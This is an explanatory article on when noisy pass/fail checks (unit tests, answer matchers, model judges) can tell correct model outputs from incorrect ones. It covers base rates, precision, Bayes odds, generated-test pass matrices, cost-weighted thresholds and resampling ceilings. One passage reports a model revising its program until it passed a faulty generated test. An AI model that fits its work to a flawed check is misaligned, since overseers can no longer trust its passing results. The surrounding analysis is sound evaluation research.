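# When a Noisy Pass/Fail Check Can Tell Correct Outputs from Incorrect Ones

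## Outputs, checks and the base rate of correctness

Language models produce programs, proofs and answers to mathematics problems faster than people can read them, so developers rely on automatic checks to sort right outputs from wrong ones. An output is any candidate whose correctness is in question. A check is anything that takes an output and returns pass or fail. The usual check for code is a unit test, which runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected value. An answer matcher compares a final answer with a reference answer. Developers can also use a second language model to judge outputs. All of these checks pass some wrong outputs and fail some right ones. The probability that a passing output is right depends on how often the check makes each kind of mistake and on what fraction of the outputs were right in the first place.

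Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for some task and 100 are correct. A test passes 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the incorrect ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Incorrect programs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The test gives the right result for 900 of the 1,000 programs, but only half of the 180 programs that pass are correct. This is because the test passes 90 of the 100 correct programs and also 90 of the 900 incorrect ones.

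The standard quantities all come from this table. The *base rate* (p) is the share of outputs in the pool that are correct, here 0.1. The *true-pass rate* (TPR) is the probability that a correct output passes, here 0.9, and the *false-pass rate* (FPR) is the probability that an incorrect output passes, here 0.1. The *margin* (J) is TPR minus FPR, here 0.8. When the margin is positive, passing is evidence of correctness, but this is only one of several things people mean when they say a check separates right from wrong. *Precision* is the share of passed or selected outputs that are correct, here 90 out of 180, or 0.5.

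It is easy to mix up the true-pass rate and precision. The first starts from a correct program and asks whether it passes; the second starts from a program that passed and asks whether it is correct. Only the second depends on the base rate:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The same test's precision changes with the share of programs that are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 programs are correct, 450 correct and 50 incorrect programs pass, so precision is 90%. If only 10 are correct, 9 correct and 99 incorrect programs pass, and precision drops to about 8%.

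Bayes' rule, which relates the two directions, is simplest in odds. The odds of correctness are the number of correct outputs for each incorrect one, so 100 correct programs against 900 incorrect ones makes odds of 1 to 9. Then

odds after a pass = odds before × TPR / FPR

In the example, the odds after a pass are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even. The rule follows from counting. Correct outputs that pass make up a share p × TPR of the pool, incorrect outputs that pass make up (1 − p) × FPR, and the ratio of these shares is the odds after a pass. For a fail, the factor is (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). Here that factor is 1/9, which lowers the odds to 1 to 81, matching the 10 correct and 810 incorrect programs in the "fail" column. So in this example, a fail is a much more reliable sign that a program is incorrect than a pass is that it is correct.

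Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the rule for a check whose errors are independent of the generator's, given whether the output is correct. The formula holds for any pool of outputs, even without that condition, if TPR and FPR are the rates on that pool. The condition matters when someone applies rates measured on one model's outputs to another's, because the rates can differ a lot between models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using a stricter test suite as the ground truth. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

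Many real checks are less accurate than the invented one. Iyengar also studied eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. If one output in ten were correct, a check with those rates would pass 93 correct and 456 incorrect outputs per thousand, for a precision of 17%. Single unit tests can be weaker still. On CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports an average false-pass rate of 80% to 86% for one test and 51% to 60% for ten tests, on programs written by two small Qwen models.

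Checks can also make the opposite mistake and fail correct outputs, even in benchmarks that developers trusted. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject functionally correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit targeted problems that were likely to be flawed, but it implies that at least about 16% of all the problems have such tests. OpenAI later reviewed the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and found roughly 30% of its tasks flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

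### One fixed check, or a pool of doubtful ones

So far we have assumed that every output gets the same check, or the same fixed suite of tests, and that its error rates have been measured. This applies when a developer already has a trusted test suite or judge and enough labelled outputs to measure it on. The only unknowns are then about the outputs.

Often no such check exists, and the model has to write the checks too. A developer asks it for, say, 16 programs and 16 unit tests, runs every program on every test, and tries to use the results to choose which program to keep. Any of the tests may be wrong. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACES* that the problem is circular, because the developer needs reliable tests to judge the code and reliable code to judge the tests, and has neither.

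A pool of generated checks therefore has its own base rate, the *share of correct checks* (t), which can be very low. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on four programming benchmarks. On average, 14.6% of the model's tests and 19.0% of its programs were correct. The share of correct tests is also quite sensitive to how the tests are generated. On LiveBench, one of the four benchmarks, *CoSPlay* reports that 9.0% of the model's tests were correct, while *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 26.5% for the same model on a benchmark of the same name. It seems safer to treat t as a property of a whole set-up, including prompts and sampling, than of a model.

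### The pass matrix

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B^4*, illustrate the second situation with a toy task, "return the sum of a and b", for which a model has produced four programs and five tests. Here is one set of programs and tests that yields their pattern of results, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

| Program | f(1,3) = 4 | f(2,2) = 4 | f(0,0) = 0 | f(1,3) = 3 (wrong) | f(2,3) = 6 (wrong) | Passes |
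|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| b + a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a × b (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| max(a, b) (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Passes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |

A table like this, with a row for each output and a column for each check, is a *pass matrix*. Its row and column sums are *pass counts*. A program's pass count is the number of tests it passes, and a test's is the number of programs that pass it. Someone choosing a program sees only the ones and zeros, not the "wrong" labels. Half the programs and three fifths of the tests are correct, yet the program with the highest pass count is multiplication, which is wrong but passes both wrong tests. Checks can also be judged by the outputs that pass them, though here a wrong test ties with a correct one at two passes each.

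A check is wrong when it fails correct outputs, typically because it expects the wrong answer. To define this precisely, Chen and colleagues assume that all correct programs for a task behave identically. The correct programs then either all pass a test, which makes it correct, or all fail it, which makes it incorrect. The assumption is reasonable for most small programming problems but fits badly when a task allows several right answers, because a test that accepts only one of them passes some correct programs and fails others.

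Generated checks can contain fairly ordinary mistakes. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) examines repairs that improved a program's score on generated tests but made it worse by an outside benchmark. One of the security tests behind these failures expects ten bytes of content from a five-byte buffer, so a program must do something unsafe to pass.

A test can be correct without being useful. For example, the test f(0,0) = 0 is correct, but every program in the table passes it. Wang and colleagues show the same difference with three generated tests for one problem. One is incorrect, another is correct but so simple that incomplete code passes it, and only the last is both correct and demanding.

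Under the assumption of identical behaviour, a correct program's results are fixed in advance: it passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. All the uncertainty lies with the incorrect programs, and two numbers describe it. The probability that an incorrect output passes a correct check is *e₁*. The probability that it passes an incorrect check is *e₀*. (Sources also write the pair as ε₁ and ε₂, θ₁ and θ₀, or p₀₁ and p₀₀.)

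*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) gives an example of a pass that e₁ counts. The task is to maintain two lists of numbers, A and B, under a series of updates, queries and copy operations. One Python program carries out "copy B into A" with the line `A = B`, which makes both names point to the same list, so a later change to one also changes the other. A test exposes the bug only if it contains a copy, then an update to one list, then a query on the other. None of the 16 selected tests contains that sequence, so the program behaves correctly on all of them and passes. It fails 4 of the 8 ground-truth tests.

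For e₀ the coincidence must be more specific, because the program must make the same mistake that the check requires. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* describes a case in which a generated test wrongly required a directory's own name, and a model then revised its program until it passed the test.

In the toy matrix, the incorrect programs pass 3 of their 6 runs against correct tests and 3 of their 4 against incorrect tests, so e₁ is 0.5 and e₀ is 0.75. In real pools, e₀ is usually much lower. For programs and tests written by CodeGen, an older code model, on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues chose e₁ = 0.4 and e₀ = 0.1 as typical values, with a base rate of 0.2 and a share of correct checks of 0.3. When they looked at individual problems across five models, most values of e₀ were close to zero, while e₁ was spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues trained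 a larger Qwen model to write tests under two reward schemes and got similar figures, with e₁ at 42.2% and 36.5% and e₀ at 14.7% and 9.1%.

The low e₀ makes sense when there are many possible wrong answers, because a wrong program and a wrong test will rarely give the same one. Wang and colleagues warn that this can fail to hold on tasks with binary outputs. If the only possible answers are yes and no, a program and a test that are both wrong on an input must agree.

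### Conditional independence

Nearly all the mathematics of combining verdicts assumes conditional independence, which means that among correct outputs, and separately among incorrect ones, learning that an output passed one check does not change the probability that it passes another. The assumption allows verdicts to be related across all outputs, but only because correct outputs tend to pass more checks than incorrect ones.

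Suppose the 900 incorrect programs also go through a second test, which has the same false-pass rate of 10%. If the two tests err independently, 90 incorrect programs pass the first and 9 of those pass the second. If both tests miss the same bugs, the same 90 programs pass both, and the second test adds nothing. Each test's false-pass rate is 10% in both cases, so measuring the tests separately can't distinguish the cases.

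The judges' errors on MATH-500 are far from independent. Eight judges checked each wrong answer, and the average judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the errors were independent, at most about 15% of wrong answers would be accepted by six or more judges, but Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were. Some wrong answers are plausible, and another judge will usually give the same verdict on them.

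With generated checks, the assumption has to cover the whole pass matrix, so each entry may depend only on whether that program is correct and whether that test is correct. Sun and colleagues regard a closely related assumption as standard when a model samples programs and tests separately. Chen and colleagues also rely on it and describe how it fails. Feeding a generated test back to the model as input for further generation makes the programs and tests dependent on each other. Two incorrect programs with similar structure and the same kind of error will tend to pass and fail together. In a mild case from the toy matrix, multiplication and max(a, b) both return 3 on the input (1, 3), so both pass the same wrong test. It is more worrying when the model misreads the problem, because its programs and tests can then share the misreading. The wrong programs pass the wrong tests, e₀ rises, and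 the resulting block of passes looks just like the one that correct programs and correct tests would produce.

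## What it means for one check to separate right from wrong

Suppose a developer has measured the true-pass and false-pass rates of one fixed check. Saying that the check "separates right from wrong" could mean at least four things, and a check can easily satisfy one of them and fail the others. The test from the opening example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, shows how much these meanings differ.

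In the weakest sense, a check separates right from wrong if a pass is evidence of correctness, which only requires J > 0. This holds at any base rate, provided the pool contains both correct and incorrect outputs. A pass on the example test multiplies the odds of correctness by 9, so if 2% of the outputs are correct, an output that passes has about a 16% chance of being correct. Aksu shows that a check is worthless by this standard only when TPR/FPR is exactly 1. A check that passes wrong outputs more often than right ones is still useful, because a developer who knows this can swap its verdicts.

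Someone might instead mean that a passed output is more likely right than wrong. For that, the correct outputs that pass must outnumber the incorrect ones that pass, so p × TPR must exceed (1 − p) × FPR. Solving for p gives the even-odds threshold:

p > FPR / (TPR + FPR)

For the example test, exactly half of the passing programs are correct when the base rate is 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.10. At a base rate of 0.02, a pass is still good evidence of correctness, but only 16% of passing outputs are correct.

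Even odds are not much use to someone who plans to run the passing programs without reading them. If they want precision above some target r, the odds after a pass must exceed r/(1 − r), which requires

p > r × FPR / (r × FPR + (1 − r) × TPR)

Setting r to 0.5 gives back the even-odds threshold. The example test reaches 95% precision only if the base rate is at least about 0.68, meaning that roughly two thirds of all outputs are correct. For 99% precision, the base rate must be at least about 0.92.

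Finally, one can ask whether the check changes a decision. Without a check, the best guess about any output is whatever most of the pool is: "wrong" if p is below 0.5 and "correct" if it is above. Below the even-odds threshold, the best guess stays "wrong" even after a pass. A similar limit applies at the top, because a fail makes an output more likely wrong than right only when

p < (1 − FPR) / ((1 − TPR) + (1 − FPR))

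For the example test, that limit is 0.90. The verdict therefore changes the best guess only when the base rate is between 0.10 and 0.90. Every check with a positive margin has such a range, but it can be very narrow. A check with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.50 changes the best guess only for base rates between about 0.48 and 0.53.

The table compares the example test with the average judge in Iyengar's MATH-500 experiment (TPR 0.931, FPR 0.507).

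| Meaning of "separates" | Example test | MATH-500 judge |
|---|---|---|
| A pass is evidence of correctness | any p | any p |
| A passed output is more likely right than wrong | p > 0.10 | p > 0.35 |
| At least 95% of passed outputs are right | p > 0.68 | p > 0.91 |
| The verdict changes the best guess | 0.10 < p < 0.90 | 0.35 < p < 0.88 |

Single unit tests on CodeContests do worse, passing 80% to 86% of incorrect programs. Even if a test passes every correct program, about 45% of all the programs must be correct for one that passes to be more likely right than wrong.

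### Earlier versions of the same thresholds

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. This is the changed-decision condition stated in terms of accuracy. At a base rate of 0.02, the example test gives the right verdict on 90% of outputs, while calling every output incorrect gives the right verdict on 98%. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), Meehl and Rosen also noticed that colleagues tended to mistake a diagnostic sign's true-pass rate for its precision.

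*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides by Vrieze (2016), gives a real example using one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, with a cutoff score of 100. In a group where 45% of people had the condition in question, the scale classified 88% of people correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. In a group where 16% had it, both methods classified 84% correctly. The formula predicts this tie. In the second group, the scale flagged everyone with the condition and 19% of those without it, so its even-odds threshold was 0.19/1.19, or 0.16, which is the base rate. A looser cutoff of 90 classified 74% of that group correctly, which is worse than guessing.

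Much lower base rates are common in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Here an intrusive record corresponds to a correct output and an alarm to a pass, so p is 2 in 100,000. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that flags every intrusive record is right in 66% of its alarms, and one that flags only 70% of such records is right in 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, even the detector that flags every intrusive record is right in only about 2% of its alarms.

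Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. One can see why by turning the target-precision condition into a requirement on the check:

FPR < TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

TPR can never exceed 1, so once it is reasonably high, improving it further gains little, whereas FPR can still fall by factors of ten or a hundred. At a base rate of 0.02, a check with a TPR of 0.9 needs an FPR below 1.8% to reach 50% precision and below about 0.1% to reach 95%.

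Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same reasoning to science, where a hypothesis "passes" when a study finds a statistically significant result. The true-pass rate is the study's power, its probability of detecting a real effect, and the false-pass rate is the significance level α, usually 0.05. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses that a field tests, a finding is more likely true than false when power × R > α. This is the even-odds threshold written in odds. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the whole argument reduces to multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio.

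One of Ioannidis's examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. A significant result from a study with 60% power multiplies the odds that an association is real by 12, which is decent evidence by the weakest standard. Yet the probability that the association is real rises only from about 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. Ioannidis also modelled bias, meaning selective analysis or reporting that turns a null result into a "finding". If this happens to 10% of the results that would otherwise have been null, the multiplier falls from 12 to 4.4. The bias also turns some misses into hits, but it mainly raises the false-pass rate, from 5% to 14.5%.

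The claim in Ioannidis's title proved more controversial than the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that more published claims are false than many people suspect, but objected that the model severely understates how much evidence studies provide. In a reply the same year, Ioannidis called the two sides' methods "practically identical" and noted that the equations work for any significance level. The dispute illustrates how pass/fail checks in general can discard information. A result that barely passes and one that passes easily get the same verdict, though the second may be much stronger evidence.

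### Discrimination and the base rate

One might object that this confuses how well a check discriminates, which seems to be a property of the check, with the share of correct outputs, which seems to be a property of the pool. In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) proposed TPR − FPR, the margin J, as an objective measure of how well a medical test discriminates between healthy and diseased people. Youden wrote that it "is independent of the relative sizes of the control and diseased groups". Another popular measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* (2015) describes it as independent of prevalence, the medical term for the base rate.

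The objection is right about evidence. If TPR and FPR stay fixed, so does J, and a pass multiplies the odds by the same factor in every pool. (Whether they stay fixed across tasks is a separate problem.) The objection is wrong about even odds, target precision and changed decisions, because those conditions all depend on p. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* (2026), a review of software that looks for signs of mental illness in people's faces, gives the example of a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. J is 0.6 at any prevalence, but precision is 50% when 20% of people have the condition and 17.4% when 5% do. A tool that looks good on a balanced data set can therefore lead to many healthy people being referred for further assessment.

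Comparing two checks by J can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a stricter test passes only 60% of correct programs but just 1% of incorrect ones. Its J is 0.59, below the example test's 0.8. Among 1,000 programs of which 100 are correct, the strict test passes 60 correct and 9 incorrect ones, so its precision is 87%, compared with 50% for the example test. It also makes fewer mistakes, 49 against 100. Its even-odds threshold is about 0.016, so a program that passes it can be probably correct even in pools where one that passes the example test is probably wrong.

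*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that choosing the option with the highest J treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable only when the base rate p is 0.5, although Youden said that the index treats them equally. In general, it treats rejecting one correct output as being as bad as passing (1 − p)/p incorrect ones. With a base rate of 0.1, rejecting one correct program counts as much as accepting nine incorrect ones, so the looser test has the higher J. Smits thinks this weighting is sometimes reasonable. In a first screening for a rare disease, a positive result may mean only a visit to a doctor, so it makes sense to worry mostly about missed cases. For someone deciding which programs to ship, accepting an incorrect program is probably worse than rejecting a correct one.

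### The "prevalence threshold"

The medical literature contains another formula that looks like a minimum base rate. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, plotted precision against the base rate and looked for the point where the curve bends most sharply. For a check with a positive margin, Balayla's expression simplifies to

√FPR / (√TPR + √FPR)

The example test has its threshold at a base rate of 0.25, where precision is 0.75. Below this threshold, a drop of one percentage point in the base rate reduces precision by more than one percentage point, and above it, by less.

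The prevalence threshold is the base rate at which a pass raises the probability of correctness the most. The slope of the curve is exactly 1 at this bend, which is the condition for the widest gap between precision and the base rate. In the example test, a pass there raises the probability from 25% to 75%, a gain of 50 points, compared with 40 points at a base rate of either 0.1 or 0.5. The test does not stop working below the threshold, although Balayla (2020), in *On the Formalism of The Screening Paradox*, called it the level below which screening tests "start to fail", and *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes classifiers below it as "less reliable".

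Balayla's COVID-19 example shows how much the interpretation of the prevalence threshold matters. A nasal swab test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% has a prevalence threshold of 9.3%. Balayla reasoned that because fewer people than that were infected at any given time, a significant proportion of positive results were false. But at a prevalence of 9.3%, about 91% of positive results are right, and at 5%, 83% still are. A positive result is more likely to be wrong than right only when prevalence is below about 1%.

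The bend also depends on the choice of axes. If both axes show the logarithm of the odds, the relation between the base rate and precision is a straight line, because a pass multiplies the odds by the same factor at every base rate. On ordinary axes, the slope has one practical use, which is to show how much an error in estimating p changes precision. If a developer believes the base rate is 0.10 but it is really 0.08, the example test's precision is 44%, not the expected 50%. The same two-point error around a base rate of 0.5 changes precision by less than one point.

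### When one error costs more than the other

Even odds is the right threshold for accepting an output only if the two kinds of error are equally bad. Let C_w be the cost of accepting a wrong output and C_r the cost of rejecting a right one. If an output is correct with probability q, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_w and rejecting it has an expected cost of q × C_r. Accepting is cheaper when

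q > C_w / (C_w + C_r)

The costs therefore determine the target precision r, and the formula for that target gives the base rate at which a pass should lead to acceptance. The upper limit moves too, since a fail now has to push the probability below r instead of below one half. For the example test:

| Cost of accepting a wrong output | Precision needed to accept | The verdict changes the decision when |
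|---|---|---|
| One ninth of the cost of rejecting a right one | 10% | 0.012 < p < 0.50 |
| The same | 50% | 0.10 < p < 0.90 |
| 19 times as much | 95% | 0.68 < p < 0.994 |

So requiring 95% precision means treating a wrong acceptance as 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. At a base rate of 0.3, the same test is useful to someone who considers the two errors equally bad, but someone who needs 95% precision should reject every output, whatever the test result.

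Medical screening often falls in the top row. In a hypothetical example from the US National Academies, early detection of a slow-growing cancer adds half a year of survival, and a false positive takes away 0.05 years because follow-up carries risks. The benefit is ten times the harm, so acting on a positive result is worthwhile once the probability of cancer exceeds 1 in 11, even though most positive results at that probability would be false alarms.

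Costs can also go into the comparison between checks. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* (2014) gives a generalized Youden index that weights the two error rates by costs and prevalence. For a pass/fail check, it amounts to replacing J with

TPR − R × FPR, where R = (C_w / C_r) × (1 − p)/p

This R is a weight, unrelated to Ioannidis's ratio. The check beats rejecting everything when its score is positive. With equal costs and a base rate of 0.1, R is 9. The example test then scores 0, because 0.1 is its even-odds threshold, and the stricter test scores 0.51, which reverses their ranking by J.

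### Accept, reject or defer

So far the developer has had to accept or reject each output based on one check. Often the developer can instead read the program, run a slow test suite or ask an expert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) considers a related option for security alarms, in which the operator waits before responding, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

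In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out the best policy for combining a "weak" check, which uses few resources, with a "strong" one, which uses many and whose verdict they treat as the truth. The weak check scores each output between 0 and 1. They assume these scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of outputs scoring 0.7 are correct. They prove that an optimal policy needs only two thresholds. It rejects outputs that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong check.

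The proof compares the average costs of three options for an output with probability q of being correct. Deferring to the strong check costs c, accepting costs (1 − q) × C_w, and rejecting costs q × C_r. Rejecting has the lowest cost when q is below c/C_r, accepting when q is above 1 − c/C_w, and deferring when q is in between. If c is so high that these two thresholds cross, deferring is never the best option, and the rule reduces to the single threshold from the previous subsection.

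A pass/fail check fits this scheme too, because a developer who knows p can convert each verdict into a probability. In the original example, 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct. Suppose each strong check carries a penalty of 1 and each error of either kind carries a penalty of 10. The thresholds are then 0.1 and 0.9. A program that passed is correct with probability 0.5, and one that failed is correct with probability 0.012, so the developer should defer on passes and reject fails. This policy uses 180 strong checks and rejects 10 correct programs, for a total penalty of 280. The total would be 1,000 if the developer accepted every pass and rejected every fail, rejected everything, or sent everything to the strong check.

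A check that isn't useful by itself can become useful when the developer can defer some outputs to a stronger check. At a base rate of 0.1, the example test alone can't improve on rejecting every output, but using it as a filter before a stronger check cuts the cost by nearly three quarters. With these costs, the best policy is to defer the passes and reject the fails for base rates between about 0.012 and 0.5, and to accept the passes and defer the fails for base rates between 0.5 and about 0.988. Below about 0.012 or above about 0.988, the test result doesn't affect what happens to an output.

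Calibration alone doesn't make a weak check useful. Kiyani and colleagues note that a check which gives every output a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about any particular output. The scores also need to be *sharp*, meaning they are often near 0 or 1, where the policy can decide without the strong check.

The penalties apply to error rates (the share of incorrect outputs that the policy accepts and the share of correct outputs that it rejects) instead of to individual errors, so a mistake about the rarer kind of output counts for more, as it does with Youden's index. If the two penalties are equal and there is no strong check, the policy with the lowest total penalty accepts any output whose probability of being correct exceeds the base rate. With a base rate of 0.02, it would accept every output that passed the example test, although 84% of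 those outputs are wrong.

The same distinction matters for the practical algorithm in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, which doesn't assume calibration. The algorithm adjusts both thresholds as strong-check results arrive, and it occasionally sends a confident case to the strong check to detect its own mistakes. On Sudoku puzzles, according to the paper's conference summary, it matched the reliability of using the strong check on everything while using that check roughly half as often. A proof shows that both error rates stay near limits the user chooses. However, limiting the false-pass rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs accepted, doesn't guarantee any particular precision. If 2% of outputs are correct and the policy accepts all of those along with 5% of the incorrect ones, only 29% of the outputs it accepts are correct.

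## Sampling until an output passes, and adding more checks

When half of the programs that pass a test are wrong, a developer can generate more programs or run more checks on each one. Generating more programs makes it more likely that one passes, but a program that passes is no more likely to be correct. Adding checks raises precision if their errors are independent. Real checks tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, and an extra check can lower precision.

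Suppose a model keeps writing programs for one task until one passes the example test (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1, base rate 0.1), and the developer keeps that program. Each attempt has a 0.09 probability of producing a correct program that passes, a 0.09 probability of producing an incorrect program that passes, and a 0.82 probability of producing a program that fails. These probabilities are the same on every attempt, so the first program to pass has a 50% chance of being correct, whether it arrives on attempt 1 or attempt 50.

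Iyengar gave the general formula in October 2026. Let a = TPR × p be the probability that an output is correct and passes, and let s = a + FPR × (1 − p) be the probability that it passes at all. The developer succeeds on attempt n if the first n − 1 outputs fail and then a correct one passes, which has probability (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ × a. Adding this up over N attempts gives a geometric series, whose sum is

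S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the precision from the opening section and doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that at least one output passes. The formula also covers a developer who draws all N outputs at once and picks at random among those that pass, because this is equivalent to shuffling the outputs and taking the first one that passes.

| Attempts (N) | At least one program is correct | Developer gets a correct program | Developer gets a wrong program | Nothing passes |
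|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% | about 0% |

With 20 attempts, the model has probably written a correct program, but the developer ends up with a correct one only 49% of the time, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

With a single attempt, the check lowers the success rate from 10% to 9%, because it rejects some correct programs and there are no further attempts to replace them. Iyengar found a larger loss of this kind with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent's patches resolved 32.5% of issues on the first try. When patches counted only if a language model rated them at least 50% likely to be right, the figure dropped to 25.1%.

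The formula also implies that a developer should stop at the first output that passes, since later passing outputs are no more likely to be correct. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests using measured error rates. Stopping early achieved about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less of the budget, and using the leftover budget on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

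Only false passes create the ceiling. If FPR is zero, a/s is 1, and a low TPR only means more attempts. This is roughly true of formal proof checkers. A developer with a very low FPR can also ignore the ceiling until N is large, because the loss in success compared with a check that never passes a wrong output is at most N × FPR × (1 − p). At an FPR of 0.1%, the loss over ten attempts is less than one percentage point.

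Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the argument for a ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, about two years before the formula. A weak model can't match a strong one, however many times it tries, if the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's passing outputs are. In the running example, the weak model can't match any model that solves more than half of the tasks on its first try. They found many cases where the weaker model couldn't catch up on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, partly because passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong.

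### An experiment with flipped verdicts

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how selection changes as a check gets worse. A model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 20.9% of the answers were correct. Hou graded the answers accurately, flipped each verdict with a fixed probability, then used the verdicts to select one answer per question. Flipping 10% of verdicts produces the same error rates as the example test. Another version of the check tested only whether the answer had the required format.

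The last column below gives what S_N predicts if every question has the same base rate of 0.209.

| Check | TPR | FPR | Correct after best-of-32 | Predicted with one base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1 | 0 | 0.772 | 1.00 |
| 10% flipped | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.70 |
| 30% flipped | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.38 |
| 50% flipped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.21 |
| Format only | about 1 | about 0.93 | 0.213 | 0.22 |

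The rates for the format check come from Hou's separate run on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with the same prompt. Nearly every answer in that run had the right format, including about 93% of the wrong ones. A pass raises the odds that an answer is correct by a factor of less than 1.1, so selecting answers that pass gains almost nothing.

Selection did worse than predicted wherever the check was informative, probably because the questions differ in difficulty. For 23% of them, none of the 32 answers was correct, so even perfect verdicts couldn't help. The overall base rate doesn't show these differences. If half of the questions had a base rate of 0.42 and the other half zero, the overall base rate would still be about 0.21, but the ceiling with 10% flips would be 43% instead of 70%. The formula applies to one task at a time, so a developer forecasting results for a whole benchmark has to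 average the tasks' ceilings, not their base rates.

Choosing the most common of the 32 answers, without any check, was right 45.5% of the time, far more often than selection with 30% of verdicts flipped. These errors were also fairly mild, because Hou flipped verdicts at random, whereas a real check may pass the same wrong answer every time it appears.

### When a wrong output is worse than none

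So far, a wrong program has counted the same as no program. Suppose instead that a correct program scores 1, no program scores 0, and a wrong program scores −C. If every task had the same base rate and error rates, a program that passed would have the same average score however many had failed before it. The developer should then either keep sampling until a program passes or never start. The example test has 50% precision, so sampling is worthwhile if C is below 1 and not if C is above 1.

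In practice, however, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often small, even though attempts themselves carried no penalty. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, used the original tests as the check and a stricter suite to judge whether programs were correct, and averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. With C = 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough C, it was zero.

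The difference again comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so those that remain are mostly hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of passes are false. Stroebl and colleagues built a model with just two kinds of task, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time per attempt. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through these numbers gives the following:

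| Attempt | Easy tasks among those still unsolved | Precision of a pass on this attempt | Change in reward if C = 1 | Change in reward if C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% | +0.449 | +0.339 |
| 2 | 17% | 58% | +0.023 | −0.038 |
| 3 | 3% | 42% | −0.011 | −0.050 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 38% | −0.010 | −0.035 |

Here "unsolved" means nothing has passed yet. The developer should stop after two attempts if C = 1 and after one if C = 2. If the harm from a wrong program is more than about five times the benefit of a correct one, the developer shouldn't use this model with these tests.

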